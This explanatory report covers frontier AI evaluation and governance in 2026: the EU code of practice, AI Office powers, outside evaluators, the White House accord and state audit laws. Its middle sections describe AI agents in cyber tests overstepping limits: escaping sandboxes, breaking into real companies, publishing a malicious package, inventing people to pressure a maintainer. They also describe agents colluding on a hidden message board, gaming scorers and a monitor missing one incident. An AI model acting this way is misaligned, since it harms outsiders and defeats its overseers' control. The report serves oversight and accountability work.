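A model reaches the developer's next tier for cyber offence if it takes over a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. Without its protections, B succeeds in two of ten. That is below the threshold, but ten attempts are not quite enough to rule out a true success rate of one half, as the earlier example with the same result showed. Because of the safety margin, the developer shouldn't record B as below the tier on this result alone. It could run more attempts, or treat B as having reached the tier and add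 the protections its framework requires.

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the developer skipped an external evaluation, it must justify that too. The AI Office should receive the report by the time B goes on the market, but the developer doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, so B could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees all the results.

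The developer may also redact the report where national security law requires it. An American company whose model the NSA had reviewed might have to leave out the agency's findings.

### The AI Office's own powers

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to a similar offer. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once enforcement began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

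The AI Office can now require a provider to supply documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can demand technical access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

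The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

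To use these powers well, the Commission needs people who can test frontier models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 employees worked on AI safety. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair.

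In 2025, the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including risk modelling and evaluations for each of the code's four specified risks. As at UK AISI, contractors will make some of the detailed choices, but the regulator will have tests that the developers did not write.

By September 2026, the Commission was also building secure environments where it could test models itself, and was discussing this work with Anthropic and OpenAI. A legal right to inspect a model is of limited use if the Commission can't run the model safely.

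### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests by 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers.

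The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It did not name them, and it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq links the figure to questions about copyright and training data, and describes a separate set about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

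Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Portuguese journalists in November that the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. She said the office had asked how they used external experts to test their models, which she described as an obligation under the AI Act (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

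Her description goes further than the law's wording. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators, and one of the Act's explanatory recitals calls for "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate. The difference matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which promised external evaluations when they signed the code. But Meta could argue that the law lets it do all the testing itself. The AI Office could answer that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes external evaluators, and a court might have to decide.

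The office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. On 6 November, the office sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

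In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". It had not announced any use of its Article 92 power to conduct its own evaluations, which most distinguishes the European system from voluntary testing.

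Formal proceedings would raise the question of when the law starts to apply. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties begin once a company places a model on the market. The AI Act also has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code would support that argument because it requires signatories to assess risks throughout development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

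### Whether industry softened the code

A critic can point to the missing performance indicators and the cut from 16 commitments to ten. The final text also lets developers set their own tiers, choose their evaluators and, in some cases, use none. It lists discrimination only as an example of a further risk, so a company must consider it but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Most leading American developers signed, which could mean that they expected the code to be only a small burden.

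The drafters could combine several commitments into one, so the number of commitments is a poor measure of strictness. The final chapter still requires developers to give testers models with few safeguards, and to hold back any model whose risks the developers find unacceptable. After release, a developer must let suitable outside evaluators test the model for free and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Neither the British nor the American government has announced terms this detailed for its agreements with developers.

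The code also makes it harder for companies to lower the standard together. It defines "best practice" as what providers accept as the best methods, but it often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a weak test would not become good enough just because every developer ran it.

The drafts show that the text changed, but not which changes companies asked for. Developers kept control over where to set the tiers, one of the most important decisions in any evaluation. The AI Office can challenge a badly chosen tier, but only if it has the expertise to recognise one. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, argued in an open letter described by Uuk that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

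Companies may get another chance to shape the rules through technical standards, which the code lets signatories rely on in some cases. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

### Whether the list of risks will go out of date

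AI changes faster than European legislation, so a list of risks written in 2025 could be missing some by 2027. The third draft of the code had an appendix with recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the code, but the final safety chapter has no such appendix.

The four risks are a minimum, and signatories also look for further risks in every full assessment. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if a serious incident or a better testing method undermines their conclusions. The four risks are also broad enough to cover new techniques. The code doesn't mention any particular benchmark, so it won't become obsolete when models start getting perfect scores on one.

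The events of 2026 support this reply. The code already covered both cyber offence and loss of control when agents attacked outside organisations. The harder problem was the rule that a model must be on the market, which is in the AI Act itself and can be changed only by new legislation.

A stable list is also harder for politicians to narrow. A European commissioner could not drop harmful manipulation from the code with a single announcement, which is how Britain and the United States narrowed their institutes' work in 2025. But the developer's own search for risks is a weaker safeguard against new ones, because a company has little reason to discover a risk that would delay its release. The AI Office and its scientific panel can help by telling companies about new risks, which signatories must then take into account.

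## Tests that reached real systems in 2026

The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that began as tests. Between January and July 2026, AI agents in several evaluations of hacking ability went beyond the simulated computers they were supposed to attack. They broke into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people, none of whom had agreed to take part.

### Who sets the limits

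Before an agent searches a simulated network for a flag, someone must decide whether it can use the internet, which systems it may attack, what passwords or access keys it gets, who monitors it and who may stop the test. These decisions are part of the evaluation's scope because they affect both the result and the risk. Without internet access, an agent can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so it may look less capable than it is.

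The limits matter especially in capability evaluations, because these usually run with the public product's filters off. The developer controls those filters and may also write the agent's instructions. If the developer hires a contractor, the contractor usually builds the simulated network and decides what the network connects to. An agency such as UK AISI designs the whole test but needs the developer's permission to switch off the filters. When organisations share the work, each can assume that another has checked the internet connection.

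| | OpenAI's internal test | Irregular's tests of Claude | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the environment | OpenAI | Irregular, a contractor | UK AISI |
| Internet access | None, except for software packages from an internal server | None intended, but the connection was open | Open on purpose |
| Instructions to the agent | Break into an assigned program through a specified flaw | Find the flag; no limits on where to look | Attack certain networks and leave others alone; no rules for using the internet |
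| Monitoring | Security alerts, which on-call staff reviewed | Mostly automated checks of some transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring of network traffic |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI set all the limits in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the internal package server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

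The technical barrier failed, and OpenAI's chronology shows that staff also missed chances to stop the test. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the known gaps and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

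Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI staff linked the alert to the break-in and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack,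 despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Many of these agents had received impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. They began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and the reviewers concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had first announced that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. The difference matters because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' reason to cheat, while removing the impossible tasks might have.

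OpenAI set the scope of the review, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and repairs. The reviewers could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but not why staff had let the tests continue. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The reviewers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

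Wijk and colleagues also knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they wrote that this affected some of their editing decisions. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, in which investigators could run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

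### Irregular and its customers

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs. All three incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, the security firm that also worked with UK AISI on token budgets.

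In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database of real customer or business records. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran before the package registry removed it. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

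Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, and neither company had checked it properly. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, about three months after the earliest incident. Two of them had not noticed anything, and Anthropic could not immediately reach the third.

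Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests and giving the models different evidence. The open internet connection made it possible for the models to do damage, but Anthropic now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

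In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, during another test by the same contractor. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Members of Congress had already argued, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the July cases on their own. The fourth case supports that criticism, since Anthropic found it only because it was preparing for an outside review. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the incident period, so its terms are broader than those OpenAI set.

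Other Irregular customers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system. It blamed this on a testing company's mistake, according to a press report reproduced in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identified the company as Irregular. Google is also on Irregular's customer list, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, but that doesn't show that any of Google's models were involved.

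CTech reports that Irregular traced the disclosed cases to one scenario, in which its engineers had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real domain. This fits the attacks on companies with matching names but doesn't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets, which Anthropic says came from different scenarios. All the cases involved an internet connection that should have been closed.

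Outside experts criticized Irregular's account. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a testing company should have solved such a problem before selling its services. Another expert complained that Irregular had given no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so outsiders could not check its claims.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, it carried out 122 runs, testing seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm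 from these actions, though it said several cases had come close to causing it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The gap suggests that Mythos 5 was more likely to leave its assigned targets, but the runs were not independent. One agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so one agent's actions could make similar actions in later runs more likely.

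The institute had told the agents which networks to attack, but not what they could do on the internet. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some instructions also contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible within the rules. In the OpenAI case, broken tasks similarly gave agents a reason to look elsewhere, but some of UK AISI's agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed.

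UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute was much quicker than the companies to discover what its agents had done, but it didn't tell OpenAI, one of the two developers involved, until 3 August, six days later. It published its report the next day, having already notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project.

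It is harder to establish when companies told governments about incidents. Anthropic's July disclosure mentions Irregular, the affected organisations and the package registry, but no public authority. Such gaps, and the cases the European Commission learned about from the press, help explain the proposals for mandatory incident reporting.

### New limits

Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations on new terms by 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default and to check this before each evaluation. Before testing begins, the evaluator should have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision and confirm that the task is solvable. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes outside the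 agreed limits and alert a person.

The terms also change how evaluators write instructions. Evaluators should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If a fault in the environment gives the model internet access, the first instruction still applies, but the second becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

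If an evaluator wants to use the internet in a test, Anthropic will help decide whether the two of them can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. This gives Anthropic more influence over outside tests, possibly including those run by public agencies such as CAISI, which also receives models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic can reasonably want a say in what such models can access, but a developer could use the same rule to make an unwelcome test less realistic by keeping it offline.

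UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that tasks are solvable. It is also reviewing past evaluations and planning an independent review with METR. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on limits with outside testers, including the conditions for stopping a test. Irregular has reportedly tightened internet access, expanded monitoring and begun putting each test's limits in writing with its clients, though the fullest list of these changes comes from the jobs site Simplify.

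The institute has also begun to measure whether models stay within a test's limits. On 28 September, it reported results for an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, through software those targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The environment was fully simulated, so no outsider was at risk.

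Evaluators run the same task many times. If each run is independent, a model with Astra's rate has a 97% chance of leaving its targets at least once in ten runs, and a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate has a 48% chance. An evaluator who uses either model without filters should therefore expect it to leave its targets eventually.

### Realistic tests and other people's systems

The best argument for open internet access during tests is that real attackers have it. If a sealed test makes a model look harmless, a developer may release it with weak protections, and the harm could be far greater than anything that happened in July. UK AISI also argues that it exists to find such behaviour before more capable models spread.

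But the people whose systems were attacked had not accepted that risk. A company that hires testers to attack its network agrees to it first and knows whom to call if something breaks. Neither the open-source maintainer nor the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into were warned. Evaluators are not entitled to use strangers as targets just because testing benefits the public, so anyone who wants a live connection should have to show what it would let them measure that a simulation could not.

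Evaluators often need much less than full internet access. UK AISI wanted agents to download tools, which an approved collection could supply. However, OpenAI had given its agents little more than such a collection, and they escaped through the server that supplied the packages. A narrow connection lowers the risk but still needs monitoring.

Full simulations protect outsiders better, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one. Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

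The same problem affects monitoring. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, and those designed to block actions during a test reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. UK AISI's alert had come from network traffic, which shows where data is going regardless of what the model writes about its situation.

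## Outside evaluators and auditors

METR could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI gave METR's researchers access. Outside evaluators usually need such an invitation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, that got little attention until the summer of 2026. They include METR and Apollo Research. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, helped Anthropic write its virology tasks.

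Public agencies also bring in outside evaluators. Apollo built the simulated trading firm for UK AISI, and the institute is planning a review of its own failed tests with METR. An agency that commissions a test chooses the subject. When a developer commissions a test, it can influence the subject, the evaluator's access, the deadline and even the wording of the report.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

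Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that worked against its developer could do damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Finally, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

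Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports its first two reasons. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so a test before release would not have covered it. The company's staff had also missed several warnings, which testing a model cannot reveal.

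An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in evaluators on these terms. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge on 12 September.

### What the two companies have done

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of the company's reports on the risks of its models, and it will publish the results of its new assessments. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

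Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of the information would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement, as they had to trust NNSA's on nuclear weapons, but an evaluator such as METR does not own the model and can publish under its own name.

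According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the non-profits it discussed pilots with would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

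Anthropic's own rule is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet the financial part, because it is so large that one client's fees would matter little, but it would fail the test in the open letter. The difference matters because a firm that doesn't need a client's money may still want to sell it more services, or sell services together with it.

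OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord it had signed in the meantime. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible, since the accord requires less than the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen the access.

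While it was negotiating these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, embedded evaluators depend on conversations with staff, who will say little if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired. A contract could solve much of this by listing what staff may share.

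### What a standard might require

Outside evaluators have no uniform rules, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that this leaves them in a weaker position than developers. Several organisations have proposed rules. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Under its proposal, a developer states its safety claims, the evaluator tries to confirm or refute them, and the public gets a report. Apollo calls this a minimal starting point and limits it to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend.

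Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The second column of the table below gives the kind of evidence each claim seems to need.

| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer | Training tasks and the rules for scoring them |
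| Strong tests and red-teaming found no tendency towards subversion | The model, enough time and realistic tests |
| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | Records of internal use |
| The developer would notice if the model reasoned about subversion | The model's written reasoning, and the monitors that read it |

The clearest argument for giving evaluators inside access is that an outsider with ordinary access to a finished model could directly test only the second claim.

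The third claim is very hard to confirm, even with full access, because it contains the word "never". If an evaluator read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempt at subversion, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a set of 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic searched after its fourth incident, would contain about 144,000 attempts. Evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, and Anthropic's first search missed a serious case.

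Basing an evaluation on a developer's claims also limits its scope, because the evaluator can choose how to test a claim but has nothing to refute if the developer makes no claim about a risk. Apollo's fixed list solves this for scheming. Somebody would have to write similar lists for biology, cyber and other risks, and developers would have to accept them.

Better access does not fix the limits of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations are less accurate for systems, or for several agents working together, than for a single model. The July incidents involved hundreds of agents, so evaluating agents together matters more than evaluating a single model, even though it is harder.

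### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign, while Meta, which was not among the five companies with such agreements in May, did. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and asks each company for four layers of control:

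- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same question
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

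The accord is voluntary, but its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

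The wording of the third layer limits what the auditor has to do. The auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. An auditor could confirm that a monitor runs every night as planned without checking whether it would catch a model that was trying to evade it. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose between two different services. An evaluator would normally test the model, but a company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor who checks only its records.

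For two months, the accord had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met administration officials and set dates, CNA reported, citing a White House statement.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company has minimum internal standards for its controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance |
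| February 2027 | The administration's task force reports to the president |

The companies are thus due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably use. This gives a good auditor a chance to improve the standards, but it also lets a company sign a contract that fixes the price and number of working days before anyone has decided how much the auditor must check.

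The accord resembles the EU code in leaving the choice of auditor to the company, but the two send the findings to different readers.

| | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | No | Anthropic, with METR's consent | Anthropic, and the public through METR's reports |
| White House accord | No, though the signatories promised it | The company | A committee of the company's board |
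| EU code of practice | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | The company | The AI Office, in the developer's report on the model |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ferguson's position is unusual because the FTC is investigating AI companies while the Force works with them on the accord.

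The Force has 120 days to report. Crowell & Moring count from Trump's announcement, which puts the deadline at 1 February. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the adoption of the Force's charter on 15 October, which would put it at 12 February. Either way, the report comes after the companies have chosen their auditors. According to Hindustan Times, it will cover risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm of too much regulation.

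At its first formal meeting, the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to conduct a separate study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Kupor has given the fullest account of how the government might check companies' claims. According to MeriTalk, he told CNBC on 12 October that officials would not simply take companies' word that they had tested their models. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. The prospect of a government check would strengthen the accord by giving auditors more reason to do their work properly. But Kupor was describing a possibility, and the dates agreed in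 December include no such check.

The Force moved faster on incident reports because of a case that involved the government. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

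The Force responded by telling developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Michael is now designing a channel for developers to warn officials of breaches, hacks and successful attempts to get around safeguards.

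The Force has not decided whether companies must use it. Its reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require notification. Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa case as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reports (MeriTalk, 2026).

By November, the Force was offering companies an incentive instead. An administration official told Bloomberg that the Force had urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer. The official argued that the old grounds for regulatory action might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

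This argument has some merit. UK AISI and the companies learned much from one another's disclosures in July and August, and a company that expects punishment will disclose less. But Kupor had named existing liability law as one of the main ways to hold developers accountable. If agencies relax enforcement before companies are required to report incidents, companies will have less to fear from an incident and from not disclosing it. The Force could avoid this by limiting the protection to companies that report promptly.

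Democrats doubt that a task force can do this job. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A future president could disband the Force as easily as Trump created it, which might leave no official to follow up on the companies' promises.

### Audits required by state law

Two states have passed laws on AI auditing. Illinois SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026, create a formal role for AI auditors and a registry of them. Crowell & Moring describes the California system as a process for validating auditors.

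The two approaches address different weaknesses in the accord. Illinois prevents developers from dropping their auditors once public attention moves on. California gives someone other than the developer a say in who counts as an auditor. Each would work better with the other, because a required audit achieves little if nobody vets the auditor, and vetting has no effect on a developer that doesn't hire one.

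Even with a registry of auditors, a developer can look for the most lenient one unless the state assigns the auditor. An audit's scope matters as much as who conducts it. If an audit checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan, the company can pass by writing an undemanding plan. To be useful, the audit report also has to reach someone with the power to act on it, such as a regulator.

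An annual audit of a developer is better suited to checking procedures than model capabilities. Procedures, such as who responds to a security alert at night, change slowly and cover many models. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra within 2026, so an auditor who visited once a year, instead of testing before each release, could miss whole generations of models.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring contains many of the same principles, including independent third-party evaluation.

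### Do companies that choose their auditors get lenient ones?

Critics told CNBC that letting AI companies write these rules is like asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. A more specific objection to paid auditors is that they want repeat business, as Thurnherr and colleagues pointed out. A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to pick one known to be lenient, so standards can slip even if nobody is dishonest.

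Some of the best evidence on outside auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. This happened far less often under the new system, and the factories in it cut their pollution.

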